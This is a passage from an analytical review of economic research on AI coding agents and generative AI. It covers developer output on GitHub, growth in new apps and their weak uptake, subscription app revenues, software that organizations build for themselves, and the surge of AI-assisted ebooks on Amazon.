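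They then divided each developer's weekly output by their average before adoption and subtracted the same ratio for the matched developer. The results below cover weeks 21 to 30 after adoption, when the first burst of experimentation had passed. A commit is a saved set of related changes, a pull request is a request for others to review and accept changes, and a release is a packaged version for users.

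| Increase in weekly output | Autocomplete | Agents alongside the developer | Agents working alone | Docker (not an AI tool) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lines of code | 228% | 741% | 658% | 183% |
| Files | 51% | 187% | 52% | 68% |
| Commits | 36% | 109% | 34% | 23% |
| Pull requests | 11% | 65% | 72% | 22% |
| Projects | 14% | 26% | 14% | 4% |
| Releases | 10% | 20% | not measured | 12% |

Adding up the effects of the three kinds of AI tool gives the study's headline figures of 180% more commits, about 50% more projects and 30% more releases. For agents working alone, the study counts only what the agents themselves produced. Those agents can't publish releases, so the 30% leaves out their effect on releases.

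Demirer and colleagues checked their method by also measuring the effect of adopting Docker, which packages software so that it runs the same way on any computer. Developers who adopted Docker also became more active, partly because it is useful and partly, perhaps, because they adopted it at a busy time. The researchers treat Docker's effect as an upper limit on the bias from busy periods. They write that the effects of AI tools are much larger at every stage, which is true of the agents that work alongside developers but not of autocomplete, which raised releases by slightly less than Docker did. If Docker's whole effect were bias, those agents would have raised releases by only about 8%.

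The effect on releases also varied widely among agents. It was 29% for Claude Code but close to zero for GitHub's own agent and for the work that users of OpenAI's Codex did themselves. Entry depends on releases more than on any other stage in the table, but the estimates for releases are the least reliable.

Averages of percentage changes give a lot of weight to people who did little before. If one developer goes from 1 commit a week to 2 and another goes from 100 to 110, the average increase is 55%, but their combined output rises only 11%. In the study, the tenth of developers who had written the least code increased their lines about 130-fold after adopting agents, while the tenth who had written the most wrote 3% less. Among the busiest tenth at each stage, commits rose by 12% and releases fell by 1%, so these developers had no large increase in code that could have shrunk by the time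 of release.

The study provides little evidence about newcomers. A percentage increase can't be calculated from zero, so the researchers had to exclude most of the sample, who had no release in the eleven weeks before adoption. They also excluded tools aimed mainly at non-developers, such as Replit and Lovable. Yet TechSpot attributes the surge in apps primarily to people with little or no coding experience. A 30% increase among established developers could not double the number of new apps, and many of their GitHub releases are new versions of old projects. Much of the growth in the App Store must have come from people the event study didn't cover, or from later and better tools.

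### A formula for the bottleneck

To explain the shrinking gains, Demirer and colleagues modeled each stage as a combination of the previous stage's output and human effort, such as reviewing and testing. Suppose the previous stage produces *A* times as much as before and human effort stays the same. Output at the next stage then grows by a factor of

$$G = \left[\theta A^{\rho} + (1-\theta)\right]^{1/\rho}, \qquad \rho = \frac{\sigma - 1}{\sigma}$$

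Here *θ* measures how strongly a stage depends on what the previous one delivers. At 0.75, 1% more input produces about 0.75% more output, as long as the change is small. The elasticity of substitution, *σ*, measures how well extra input can replace human effort. At 0, it can't replace any, and output is stuck at what people can handle. The researchers chose the values that best matched the results for autocomplete, *θ* = 0.75 and *σ* = 0.25, which make *ρ* equal to −3. The formula then becomes

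$$\frac{1}{G^3} = \frac{0.75}{A^3} + 0.25$$

Autocomplete raised lines of code by 228%, so *A* is 3.28 and its cube is about 35.3. The right-hand side is then 0.271, so *G* is 1.54, or 54% more files. Using 1.54 as the new *A* gives 30% more commits, and the remaining stages are calculated the same way.

| | Lines | Files | Commits | Pull requests | Projects | Releases |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
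| Autocomplete, formula | 228% (given) | 54% | 30% | 19% | 13% | 9% |
| Autocomplete, measured | 228% | 51% | 36% | 11% | 14% | 10% |
| Agents alongside the developer, formula | 741% (given) | 58% | 32% | 20% | 13% | 9% |
| Agents alongside the developer, measured | 741% | 187% | 109% | 65% | 26% | 20% |

The close match for autocomplete is weak evidence for the model, because the researchers chose *θ* and *σ* to produce it. The mismatch for agents is more informative. The calculation is for a tool that only writes lines of code, with people doing all the later work. Agents raised output at every later stage by much more than predicted, presumably because they also organize files and help prepare changes for review.

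If *A* grew without limit, the term 0.75/*A*³ in the formula would vanish, and there would be 59% more files. After the other four stages, releases would rise by less than 9.5%, compared with 9.1% for autocomplete. Free and unlimited code would therefore add almost nothing to the gain from autocomplete, because people would still have to review the code, fit it together and decide whether it was ready.

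That ceiling is probably too low, because the formula holds human effort fixed at each stage, a simplification Demirer and colleagues acknowledge. A developer who saves ten hours of typing can spend some of them on testing. The measured 20% for agents is already twice the ceiling. AI tools are also taking on more of the later work. Demirer told Eastwood, in *AI boosts worker productivity*, that some bottlenecks are "truly technical and mechanical tasks" that people do because AI isn't yet good at them. Among the first users of Claude Code, the gain in commits rose sharply after Opus 4.5 came out in November 2025. The study's GitHub data end in March 2026, so they cover only the first months of that change.

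### How new apps fared in their first three months

Releasing an app does not guarantee that people will use it. Demirer and colleagues also tracked new software in Apple's App Store, Google Play, the Chrome Web Store (add-ons for Google's browser) and SourceForge (an older site for desktop programs). They left out apps from Apple, Google, Microsoft and Samsung because phones often come with them installed. For each month's new releases, they added up the ratings or downloads from the first three months after release.

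| | New releases per month | Total use of each month's releases | Share with almost no audience |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apple App Store | 30,000 to 50,000 until early 2025, about 100,000 by April 2026 | roughly stable | 79% to 86% (under 10 ratings) |
| Google Play | 42,000 in January 2025, about 60,000 by mid-2026 | roughly stable | small rise (about 100 downloads or fewer) |
| Chrome Web Store | about 5,000 in 2023, about 13,000 by mid-2026 | falling, as before | 18% to 31% (under 10 downloads) |

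Entry didn't grow everywhere. Monthly releases on Google Play had fallen from more than 120,000 in mid-2020, so the recent increase reversed only a small part of a long decline. Google also removes many more apps than the other stores do, which makes its counts less steady. Growth on the Chrome Web Store began in 2024, before coding agents were widely available, perhaps because browser add-ons are simple enough for autocomplete to help. SourceForge showed no acceleration, which the researchers attribute to its developers using AI less.

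Demirer and colleagues conclude from the flat totals that the extra apps included no major new hits and didn't add up to a valuable long tail. If many small apps had each drawn a few people who would otherwise have used nothing, total use would have grown with the number of releases. The flat totals are good evidence against a large expansion of the market within three months of release.

### More small successes from a smaller share

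Users could still have gained by switching to apps that suit them better, even if total use did not change. Demirer and colleagues reasoned that such switching would give the new apps at least a modest audience. The share of new apps with almost no audience rose instead, so they declared better matching "ruled out". In their introduction, they say only that the evidence does not strongly support it.

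The cautious version is right, because the number of apps that find an audience can rise while their share of releases falls. On iOS, the share with at least 10 ratings fell from about 21% to about 14%, so the number of these apps still grew if releases rose by more than half (21/14 = 1.5). Sensor Tower reports that releases rose 60% in December 2025 and 84% in the first quarter of 2026. The next table applies the two shares to releases in the first quarters of 2025 and 2026.

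| New iOS apps | First quarter of 2025 | First quarter of 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| All releases | about 128,000 | 235,800 |
| Share with at least 10 ratings | 21% | 14% |
| Number with at least 10 ratings | about 26,900 | about 33,000 |
| Number with fewer than 10 | about 101,200 | about 202,800 |

By this estimate, the number of small successes grew by 23% while the number of near-total failures doubled. The calculation combines two companies' data and assumes that the 14% share still applied in early 2026. If the share had fallen to 11.4% by then, the number of small successes would not have grown. Using December's growth rate of 60% instead, the number rose by only 7%, and rounding in the two shares could account for nearly all of that rise. On the Chrome Web Store, the share with at least 10 downloads fell from 82% to 69%, so the number of small successes rose if releases grew by more than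 19% over the same period.

Demirer and colleagues are still right about most of the additional apps. The estimate implies that only about 6,100 of the roughly 108,000 extra releases in early 2026, or 6%, added to the number of apps with 10 ratings. But that is still 6,100 more apps with some audience in a single quarter, so many users may have found one that suits them better.

Ten ratings don't prove that an app is widely used, because a developer can get them from ten friends. The ratings also don't show what people stopped using when they started using a new app, or whether they were happier afterwards. An app with only ten ratings is also far from earning its developer a living. An app that someone made purely for their own use counts as a failure by this measure, even if it works perfectly.

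Ratings were also spread more thinly among the small successes. If total ratings stayed the same while 23% more apps passed the threshold, the average number of ratings among those apps must have fallen by about 19% or more. A maker who reached the threshold in 2026 could therefore expect a smaller audience than one who reached it a year earlier.

### Weak apps or crowded stores

Demirer and colleagues offer two explanations for why use didn't grow with the number of apps. One is that the additional apps aren't very good. AI can write a working app quickly, but someone still has to test, polish and change it until people want it. When apps take less work to make, people also try ideas that nobody would have spent months on before. TechSpot describes complaints that some of the new apps are clones of established ones or don't work as advertised.

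The other explanation is that good apps go unnoticed. Search results and recommendations have a limited number of prominent places, and more apps compete for them. Average use per app would then fall even if the new apps were as good as the old ones.

Both explanations predict more releases, flat total use and a growing share of apps without an audience. The store data cover only these outcomes, so they cannot distinguish between the explanations. People download or rate an app only if they find it and want it, so an app with no ratings may have gone unnoticed or may have been seen and not wanted. The researchers could judge quality only from the same ratings and downloads.

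An experiment like van de Rijt's random donations on Kickstarter could separate problems of discovery from problems of quality. A store could feature randomly chosen new apps prominently for a week. Discovery would be the main problem if people who installed the apps kept using them, and quality would be if most people deleted them. Existing data could also help. Developers with a record of popular apps are probably still making decent ones, so a drop in the early use of their new releases would suggest crowding. This evidence would not be conclusive, because those developers also use AI tools and may now release apps they would once have abandoned.

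Better search and recommendations would help makers only if good apps are going unnoticed. If most of the new apps are weak, promoting them would waste users' time, much as the false rankings in Salganik and Watts's music market led people to songs they didn't want.

Time may also be part of the explanation. Demirer and colleagues point out that developers learn from early users and often need several versions to make an app good. Some of the growth in the number of new apps may come from demand for AI features that didn't exist before, rather than from cheaper production.

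### Waiting for Apple's review

Apple's reviewers check every app before it goes on sale, which adds another human stage between the code and the user. In the spring of 2026, Apple denied that reviews were taking longer. It said it handled 90% of submissions within 48 hours and took 1.5 days on average, according to AppleInsider's *Vibe coding significantly boosted App Store review submissions in 2025*. 9to5Mac reported that a person still had to look at every submission, with growing help from AI tools. Tsai (2026), who blogs about Apple software, thought something had changed and pointed to a measure that Apple had reported earlier.

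By October, several small and mid-sized game studios reported waiting up to several weeks for App Store review. One had five apps that had been waiting more than a week, although Google had approved all five within 24 hours, according to Mobilegamer.biz's *App Store review times are being dragged down* (2026). The studios spoke anonymously to protect their relationships with Apple. Another studio, whose game had been on sale for about five years, had noticed no change in how quickly Apple approved its updates.

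Apple told Mobilegamer.biz that over the previous twelve weeks it had processed an average of 378,000 submissions a week, up from a little over 200,000 in the spring. The average review still took 1.5 days, and minor updates took 14 hours. Apple also said it was giving priority to updates of existing apps, automating more of the work and discouraging developers from resubmitting apps without fixing known problems. It said some new apps took longer because they needed more scrutiny.

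Apple's average and the studios' complaints can both be accurate, because most submissions are not new apps. Sensor Tower's count for the first half of 2026 works out to about 21,500 new apps a week, roughly a tenth of the submissions that Apple reported in the spring. If new apps still make up a tenth and everything else takes 14 hours, like a minor update, new apps would have to wait almost ten days for the overall average to be 1.5 days. If everything else takes a full day, new apps would have to wait six days. The claim that 90% of reviews finish within 48 hours also allows for long waits, since the slowest tenth could consist almost entirely of new apps.

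Reviewing updates before new apps protects people who already use an app, but it also favors established makers, because a newcomer has nothing to update. Newcomers now lose part of the time they save by writing apps with AI tools to waiting for review. Long waits also slightly distort the release counts, which don't yet include apps still in review.

In June, Apple also became stricter about apps that add nothing of value to the store, after announcing that developers were submitting more than 1,000 apps an hour (Burkhardt, 2026, *Apple needs a better solution for the App Store's vibe coding flood*). Removing clones could make good new apps easier to find, but some rejections appear to be mistakes. One small studio told Mobilegamer.biz that Apple had flagged its games as spam or copies because of ordinary features of their gameplay or visual style. A newcomer who gets such a rejection has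 few alternatives, since in most of the world the App Store is the only practical way to distribute an iPhone app.

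## What apps earn, and apps made for their own makers

Ratings and downloads do not show how much money an app makes. The largest published set of income figures comes from RevenueCat, a company that sells developers tools for billing subscribers. According to PPC Land (2026), about a fifth of the world's subscription app revenue passes through those tools. RevenueCat's *State of Subscription Apps 2026* (2026) covers more than 115,000 apps.

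### Income a year after launch

A year after launch, the median app in RevenueCat's data earned about $72 a month. A quarter of apps earned more than $429, and a tenth earned more than $2,574. The median game earned less, at $56, but a tenth of games earned more than $4,554.

RevenueCat calls the $72 an average in its summary of the report, but it is a median. The mean must be at least $340, because the best-paid apps pull it up.

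An app that earns $1,000 a month is worthwhile as a side project, while one that earns $10,000 could support a developer or two after the store's commission, advertising and tax. RevenueCat reports how many new apps reach each of these levels within their first two years. The table compares the last three editions of its report, and also draws on RevenueCat's *State of Subscription Apps 2024* (2024), The Hustle (2024) and Shein's *Bad News for App Developers* (2025).

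| | 2024 edition | 2025 edition | 2026 edition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apps in the sample | about 30,000 | over 75,000 | over 115,000 |
| Monthly income after a year, middle app | just under $50 | | $72 |
| Top quarter earned at least | $223 | | $429 |
| Top tenth earned at least | $971 | | $2,574 |
| New apps that reached $1,000 a month | 17.2% | 19% | 17.3% |
| New apps that reached $10,000 a month | 3.5% | 5.3% | 4.6% |

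Both success rates fell between the last two editions, but neither is lower than in the 2024 edition. The main exception to the recent fall was games, where the share that reached $10,000 rose to about 9%.

The fall in the success rate from 19% to 17% is weak evidence about the effect of coding agents. 9to5Mac's *New report looks into the sustainability of the subscription app market* (2026) presents these figures as results for 2024 and 2025, but they cover an app's first two years. If RevenueCat counted only apps with two full years of data, the newest ones came out around the start of 2024, about a year before coding agents arrived. If it also counted younger apps, many had only a few months to reach the threshold, so a surge in launches would lower the success rate by itself.

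The number of winners may have grown while the success rate fell. Developers released 43% more new subscription apps in 2023 than in 2022, according to Appfigures data in RevenueCat's 2024 edition. If the last two success rates applied to those two years of launches, the number of apps reaching $10,000 a month would have grown by about 24%. Monthly launches rose from about 2,000 in January 2022 to more than 14,700 in January 2026. At that volume, the number of winners would fall below its 2022 level only if the success rate fell below about a seventh of the earlier rate.

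### What the minimum size leaves out

RevenueCat includes only apps that have subscription revenue and pass a minimum number of installs or amount of revenue, which leaves out most complete failures. If it left out one failed app for every app it included, the share of all apps reaching $10,000 would be 2.3% instead of 4.6%, and the median app would earn almost nothing. The figures could also miss a surge in failures, because new apps without subscribers aren't counted.

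The 2024 edition used data from all 30,000 apps that had RevenueCat's tools installed, so the minimum introduced later could explain part of the rise in the median from under $50 to $72.

*How much does a subscription app make?* (2026), from RevenueCat's competitor Adapty, has a similar gap because it leaves out apps that earned nothing. Of the new subscription apps it includes, 57.7% earned less than $1,000 in their first year and 7.9% earned more than $100,000.

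According to Appfigures, whose data are not limited to RevenueCat's customers, apps launched before 2020 took 69% of all subscription revenue in January 2026, while those launched in 2025 or later took 3%. Established apps still collect money from people who subscribed years ago, so they would take most of the revenue even if new apps were doing as well as ever. A fairer test of how new apps are doing would compare that 3% with the share that apps of the same age took in earlier Januaries. Newcomers could still break through a few years ago, because apps from 2022 and 2023, lifted by a handful of big successes, now earn more in total than those from 2020 and 2021.

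### Fast growth and large size

RevenueCat also reports that "the top 10% of apps grew 306%" in a year, while the middle app grew about 5% and the bottom quarter shrank by at least 33%. RevenueCat ranked apps by how fast they grew, so the top 10% can include small apps, such as one that went from $50 to $203 a month. Subscription Insider's *RevenueCat Data Shows Subscription App Growth Concentrating at the Top* (2026) takes the figures to mean that the strongest companies are capturing more of the gains, but growth rates alone don't show this.

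For example, suppose one app earns $10,000 a month and nine others earn $100 each. Over the next year, the big app grows 5%, one small app grows 306%, and the rest stay the same. The top tenth by growth is the small app, which now earns $406 a month. The big app's share of revenue has fallen from 92% to 90%.

Growth rates can vary widely even when inequality doesn't change. If an app earning $100 and an app earning $400 swap earnings, the first grows 300% and the second shrinks 75%, but the market is as unequal as before.

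Adapty's data rank apps by revenue. In *94.5% of subscription revenue goes to 10% of apps*, Kharlan (2026) reports that the top tenth's share of subscription revenue rose from 92.7% in 2023 to 94.5%. The median app's monthly revenue fell from $627 to $492 in one year. The sample covers more than 16,000 apps that use Adapty's tools and, according to Adapty's *State of In-App Subscriptions 2026* (2026), excludes apps with too little data.

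This is the best recent evidence that the top share is growing, but the share earned by a fixed percentage of apps can rise simply because small apps enter, as in the ten-app example. To produce the increase here, new apps would only have to enlarge the top tenth enough to include apps that already earned 1.8% of the revenue. The falling median suggests that many small apps did enter.

Sensor Tower's data show the opposite trend in earlier years. Cruz (2022), in *91% of App Revenue Comes from the Top 1% of Publishers*, found that the top 1% of publishers took 91% of revenue across Apple's and Google's stores in the first half of 2022, their lowest share since 2019. Each publisher may own several apps. Nelson (2016), in *94% of U.S. App Store Revenue Comes From the Top 1%*, reports 94% for early 2016, but only for Apple's American store.

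Nearly all the revenue went to a few thousand publishers, but none of them dominated. The top 1% consisted of 1,800 publishers. The largest, Tencent, had about 7% of revenue and the second largest, ByteDance, had about 3%, so the HHI cannot have been higher than about 0.03.

Total spending has also grown. People spent $85.6 billion on apps other than games in 2025, 21% more than the year before, and $81.8 billion on games, according to Sensor Tower estimates in TweakTown's *Mobile apps made $3.8 billion more than games in 2025*. In Adapty's data, the bottom 90% of apps saw their share of income fall from 7.3% to 5.5% over two years, so their combined income shrank only if the whole market grew by less than 33% in that time. Jacob Eiting, RevenueCat's chief executive, hopes that cheap apps for small niches will bring in more spending, after a difficult period in which supply grows faster than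 demand.

### The cost of gaining a user

Eiting also expects the new apps to make it more expensive to win customers. Developers may use part of their savings from coding agents to outbid one another for advertising space, as Sutton's theory of promotion costs would predict.

Advertisers paid an average of $3.03 per install on iOS and $0.76 on Android in the first quarter of 2026, according to data from the measurement firm Singular cited in Searchlab (2026). The average across both platforms was $1.24, up 12%.

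Suppose a developer saves $10,000 on programming and spends it on iPhone advertising. That buys 3,300 installs at $3.03 each. In RevenueCat's data, the median app turns 2% of installs into paying customers within 35 days, and the median revenue per paying customer is $23 in the first year. At those rates, the developer gains 66 customers, who bring in about $1,500 that year.

Adapty's figures also suggest that advertising loses money for a typical app. Over twelve months, median revenue per install ranged from $0.59 for entertainment apps to $1.21 for health and fitness apps. North American users brought in about twice as much in most categories, which is still less than $3.03.

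Advertising can be profitable for apps that earn much more per user. Apps that require payment up front brought in a median of $3.09 per install within 60 days, compared with $0.38 for apps with a free version. Apple's search ads also reach people who are already looking for something, and in RevenueCat's 2024 edition, users who came through those ads were worth about ten times as much as the average user. Apps with such customers can afford to bid more for ads, which raises the price for everyone else.

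Kharlan argues that this advantage reinforces itself, because apps with more revenue can run more tests of prices and designs, which raises their income per customer and lets them spend more on advertising. Apps that ran at least 50 tests had a median revenue of $914,734, compared with $48,848 for apps that ran one. But large apps also have more users to test on, so the comparison doesn't show that testing made them large. Adapty sells tools for running such tests.

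Shopping apps have become more dependent on paid installs, which made up 42% of their installs in the first half of 2026, up from about 33% in 2024, according to data from the measurement firm Adjust reported by PPC Land (2026). A paid install cost $3.28 in the United States, 22% more than in 2025, but the worldwide median barely moved, at $1.08, and the price in India fell by more than half. Many shopping apps belong to large retailers, whose advertising budgets have little to do with coding agents.

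The figures for games are more consistent with extra competition using up developers' savings. Studios spent $25 billion on attracting players in 2025, 3.8% more than the year before, while PPC Land reports that the cost of an install rose 30% to $0.56. If both figures applied to the same studios, the larger budget would have bought about 20% fewer installs. AI has also made ads cheaper to produce. Leading game advertisers made 25% to 30% more versions of their ads in 2025, according to Blak's *Global gaming UA spend reaches $25B in 2025, AppsFlyer report shows*. Next Big Games' *Gaming User Acquisition Trends 2026* (2026) notes that players' attention did not grow at the same pace.

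These prices don't prove that new apps caused the increase. A better test would be whether advertising prices rose most in the categories with the most new apps.

### Software that customers build for themselves

Some makers don't need to attract users, because they built the software for themselves. *The Customer Is the Builder*, an October 2026 study by three researchers at the University of Utah, examines whether organizations now use coding agents to make tools they would otherwise have bought.

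The researchers compare the full cost of buying an app with the full cost of building one. Buying includes the subscription, setup, administration and the cost of being tied to one seller. Building includes writing and checking the code, switching to the new tool, hosting, upkeep and the expected cost of failures.

The cost of upkeep can determine whether building an app is cheaper than buying one. Suppose a team pays $2,400 a year for a screen recorder. An employee with a coding agent could write a replacement for $300, test it for another $300 and host it for $100. With one hour of upkeep a month at $80 an hour, the replacement costs $1,660 in the first year, so building is cheaper. If upkeep takes three hours a month, the total rises to $3,580, and buying would be cheaper even if writing the code cost nothing.

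To see whether substitutes were becoming more common, the researchers first chose 12 commercial products, including Adobe Photoshop, Grammarly, Notion and the screen recorder Loom, and then searched for alternatives. A broad search found 575 open-source projects that seemed to do the same main job, a third of them created after February 2025. The researchers matched some projects by keywords, so they treat 575 as an upper limit. Only 45 projects named the commercial product in their description and had bookmarks from at least 50 users.

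A project can also grow very quickly without becoming a usable substitute. The Craft suite, 12 open-source applications meant as alternatives to products such as Photoshop, Word and Excel, reached 2.6 million lines of code in 12 days of public development. Its makers rated the typical application only 50% ready for real work.

The researchers found little sign that customers had stopped buying software. Packaged software rose from 46.3% of US software investment in 2022 to 49.6% in 2025, while software that firms built themselves fell from 14.0% to 13.3%. However, these statistics value in-house software by what firms pay their developers, so they would not capture an increase in what the same staff can build. Installs of commercial tools through Homebrew, a program for installing Mac software, also grew. Yearly installs of Postman, a tool for developers, rose from 63,350 in 2019 to 139,258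 in 2026. Its open-source rival Bruno reached 54% of Postman's installs, but Bruno existed before ChatGPT.

Surveys give more support to the idea that customers are building instead of buying. In a McKinsey survey with 1,719 responses, 32% said their organization had decided against buying at least one product or feature because it could build it with coding agents. The survey counts a company that skipped one purchase the same as one that skipped fifty, so it does not show how much money sellers lost. In a Stack Overflow survey, 18.6% of developers who build software for their own organizations said they were replacing paid vendors. Far more were writing small scripts or internal tools for their team.

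### Private tools and the count of failures

Most private tools never reach an app store, so release counts don't include them. Some do, perhaps because a store is an easy way to put an app on the phones of a family or club, and these apps count as failures in the ratings data.

The share of new iOS apps with at least 10 ratings fell from about 21% to about 14%, and personal apps are unlikely to explain the whole fall. To do so, they would have to make up a third of the releases Tilley reported for the first quarter of 2026, or almost 79,000 apps, and none of the releases a year earlier.

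Many newcomers want customers. About 11,300 new iOS apps with subscriptions came out in January 2026, or roughly one in seven new iOS apps if that month matched the quarter's average pace. In January 2022 the share was about one in 27. The other apps may earn money from advertising or single purchases, or their makers may not be trying to earn any. A developer who sets up subscription billing is trying to sell something, so RevenueCat's figures are a fairer test of commercial failure than ratings are.

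When a customer of paid software builds a private tool instead of switching to a competitor, the subscription money leaves the market. Sellers of narrow tools seem most exposed to this loss. All six open-source alternatives to the screen recorder Screen Studio that the Utah researchers found appeared after February 2025. Narrow tools are also the easiest products for a newcomer to make with a coding agent, so the fall in entry cost that lets newcomers in may also take away some of their customers.

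Sellers may have to lower their prices before anyone cancels. A team that could build its own screen recorder for $1,660 a year has a strong argument for paying less than $2,400. Sellers are better protected if their product needs constant upkeep, holds data that many people share, or carries legal responsibility.

Customers can also replace a paid tool without building anything. The Utah researchers found no new open-source alternatives to QuillBot, which rewrites sentences, possibly because people can now ask a general chatbot to do that.

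## Books on Amazon since ChatGPT

About 100,000 new English-language ebooks came out on Amazon each month from 2020 to mid-2022. By late 2025, three years after OpenAI released ChatGPT, the number had passed 300,000 a month, according to Reimers and Waldfogel. Anyone can list a book there for almost nothing through Kindle Direct Publishing, Amazon's self-publishing service. Researchers can study the effect of AI more directly in books than in apps, because detection software can pick out AI-written text. Two teams have used such software to find out how AI-assisted books sell and how other books fare alongside them.

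### Ten million ebooks

Amazon doesn't publish its number of new releases, so Reimers and Waldfogel searched the site for each of 30 categories and each month from 2020 to 2025 and counted the results. They found about ten million ebooks. For each category and month, they picked ten random pages of results with 16 books each, for a sample of 331,360 books. The sample includes as many books from a small category as from a large one, so they weighted each book by the number of releases it represents.

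They also ran 1,000-word previews of 48,193 of these books through an AI-text detector made by Pangram Labs. They counted a book as containing AI text unless the detector judged its preview fully human. The table combines their yearly release counts with the share of books in which they found AI text.

| New ebooks on Amazon | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All releases | 1.29 million | 1.76 million | 1.84 million | 3.08 million |
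| Share with AI text | near zero | 23% | 34% | 53% |
| Releases with AI text | near zero | 0.41 million | 0.62 million | 1.62 million |
| Releases without AI text | 1.29 million | 1.35 million | 1.22 million | 1.45 million |

AI-assisted books account for about nine-tenths of the growth between 2022 and 2025. Their true share may be higher, because some books may contain AI text only after the preview ends.

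New releases grew fastest in practical nonfiction. Reimers and Waldfogel compared each category's busiest month in 2025 with its busiest in 2022. Releases rose about ninefold for travel books and fivefold for self-help books. They tripled for romance and fell slightly for books on education and teaching.

Amazon disputes these figures. According to FlowingData, the journalist Kashmir Hill reported in *The New York Times* that Amazon's internal metrics did not show that level of growth. Amazon would not share its own numbers. If total releases had stayed at their 2022 level, the 53% AI share found by the detector would mean that the number of human-written books had halved. So some growth is likely, though it could be smaller than the searches suggest.

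The early part of the surge did not appear in official registers, perhaps because many self-publishers never register their books. Reimers and Waldfogel found no increase through 2024 in ISBNs, the numbers that identify books for the trade. But the number of American self-published titles with an ISBN rose 38.7% in 2025, to more than 3.5 million, according to figures cited in *Generative AI floods and dilutes the market for books* (Chakrabarty, Liu and colleagues, 2026).

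### Limits on uploads

Amazon has twice tightened its limit on new titles. In September 2023, it capped each publisher at three a day, while saying that it had not "seen a spike in our publishing numbers" (Publishers Weekly). In September 2026, it cut the limit to two titles per format a week to combat a flood of AI-generated books, according to *Amazon Cuts KDP Weekly Upload Limit* (Holloway, 2026). One publisher can therefore release at most 104 ebooks a year, down from about 1,100.

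Few authors come near even the lower limit. In eight small subcategories that Reimers and Waldfogel studied in full, the tenth most prolific author released about 20 books a year until 2022 and just over 100 in 2025. One author had 456 titles there, with 37 ratings in total. Blocking such books may make search results less cluttered, but it adds almost nothing to other authors' income because hardly anyone was buying them. The limit also would not reduce the output of a million people who each published one book.

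Amazon requires authors to tell it when a book contains AI-generated text, but it doesn't tell readers. The disclosure requirement has not changed since September 2023, according to Entangled Text's *95 copies of Amazon's KDP AI rule show no change since 2023* (2026), which compared archived copies of Amazon's guidelines.

### Turning ratings into a measure of use

Amazon doesn't reveal sales either, so Reimers and Waldfogel used the number of ratings each book had received. Older books have had longer to collect them. To correct for this, the researchers recorded every book's ratings on two dates, February 6 and April 5, 2026, and calculated how fast books of each age were gaining new ones. They then projected each book's total to an age of 72 months:

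$$\tilde r = r_\tau\, e^{\,g(\tau)+g(\tau+1)+\dots+g(72)}$$

Here *r*<sub>τ</sub> is the number of ratings at the book's current age, *τ*, and each *g* is the growth rate at one age. Suppose ratings typically grow by 50% between ages one and two, and by another 60% by age six. A one-year-old book with 20 ratings would count as having 48. Books without ratings receive a small expected number, based on how often unrated books of the same age gained their first rating between the two dates.

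Ratings are a rough guide to sales. For ebooks released between 2017 and 2020, the correlation between log ratings and log sales was almost 0.4 one month after release and 0.6 after seven months.

The projection is least certain for AI-assisted books. Its growth rates for later ages come from books that were several years old in 2026, written before AI tools could produce long texts. If AI-assisted books lose their readers sooner than those older books did, the projection overstates their use, especially for books from 2025, which had been out for only a few months to a little over a year.

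By this measure, AI-assisted books were used 61% less than human-written books from the same category and month. Their sales ranks were also worse, so the gap isn't only due to their readers leaving fewer ratings. Their average star rating was 0.2 lower. Use of the average human-written book stayed roughly constant. The overall average fell after 2022 because AI-assisted books made up a growing share of releases, though the gap between the two groups narrowed each year.

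In 2025, AI-assisted books in the eight subcategories drew 78% less use than other books. The difference was only 29% when Reimers and Waldfogel compared books by the same author, so much of the gap reflects who uses AI. In these subcategories, more than 40% of books by authors who debuted after 2022 contained AI text, compared with about 10% of those by earlier authors. Among the earlier authors, the less successful ones used AI more.

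Authors who debuted before the AI surge have released more books since 2024. *AI and the Quantity and Usage of Creative Products* (Reimers and Waldfogel, 2026), the newest version of the study, also finds that their output without AI has held steady. Studies of image sites have found crowding out among illustrators, but the number of books that established authors release shows no sign of it. These counts don't show whether those authors earn as much as before.

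### Better books below the top

Reimers and Waldfogel ranked the books in each category and month by use to see whether the extra releases had improved the book at a given rank. In the May 2026 version of their study, faster growth in releases brought no detectable improvement at ranks 1 to 200. Below rank 200, the book at a given rank did improve, and the effect grew further down the ranking. Beyond rank 600, 10% more releases were associated with about 12% more use at a given rank. In the January version, there was no change at ranks 1 to 100, and there were gains over roughly the next thousand ranks.

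These gains do little for authors' livelihoods, because even at rank 100, most books sell far too few copies to support a writer. In the January version, Reimers and Waldfogel used ratings to estimate how many copies a book sold in its first five years, including Kindle Unlimited loans.

| Rank within category and month | Average copies in five years | Median copies in five years |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 2,291 | 686 |
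| 1,000 | 397 | 57 |

Even if the median book at rank 1,000 sold twice as many copies as before, it would sell only 114 in five years. Readers get a better choice of minor books, but few of the books' authors become winners.

### A modest gain for readers

The newest version of the study concludes that AI-assisted books have raised consumer surplus "only modestly". The May version put the gain at 0.44% for 2023, 3.26% for 2024 and 7.23% for 2025. Each figure compares how much readers gained from all the year's new ebooks with how much they would have gained from only those without AI text. The comparison assumes that authors would have released the same human-written books whether or not AI-assisted books existed.

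Reimers and Waldfogel calculated these gains with a model of how readers choose. When new ebooks make up a small part of what people could be reading or doing, the model reduces to a simple approximation:

$$\frac{\text{surplus with AI-assisted books}}{\text{surplus without them}} \approx \left(\frac{\text{use of all new books}}{\text{use of human-written new books}}\right)^{1-\sigma}$$

The parameter *σ* measures how closely new ebooks substitute for one another. When *σ* is near 0, an additional book mostly attracts people who would not otherwise have read a new ebook, and when it is near 1, the book takes almost all its readers from other new ebooks. Reimers and Waldfogel used 0.443, from their earlier research on book reviews. With this value, one can work backwards from the reported gains to estimate the share of use that went to AI-assisted books and how much use human-written books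 lost to them.

| | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI-assisted share of releases | 23% | 34% | 53% |
| AI-assisted share of use (implied) | about 1% | about 6% | about 12% |
| Gain in consumer surplus | 0.44% | 3.26% | 7.23% |
| Use lost by human-written books (implied) | about 0.3% | about 3% | about 5% |

The model thus implies that readers gained while human authors lost. The size of each effect depends on *σ*, which is higher when books are more alike. Extra books then help readers less and hurt other authors more. If *σ* were 0.75, readers would have gained only 3.2% in 2025, and human-written books would have lost about 9% of their use. If it were 0.25, readers would have gained 9.8%, and human-written books would have lost about 3%.

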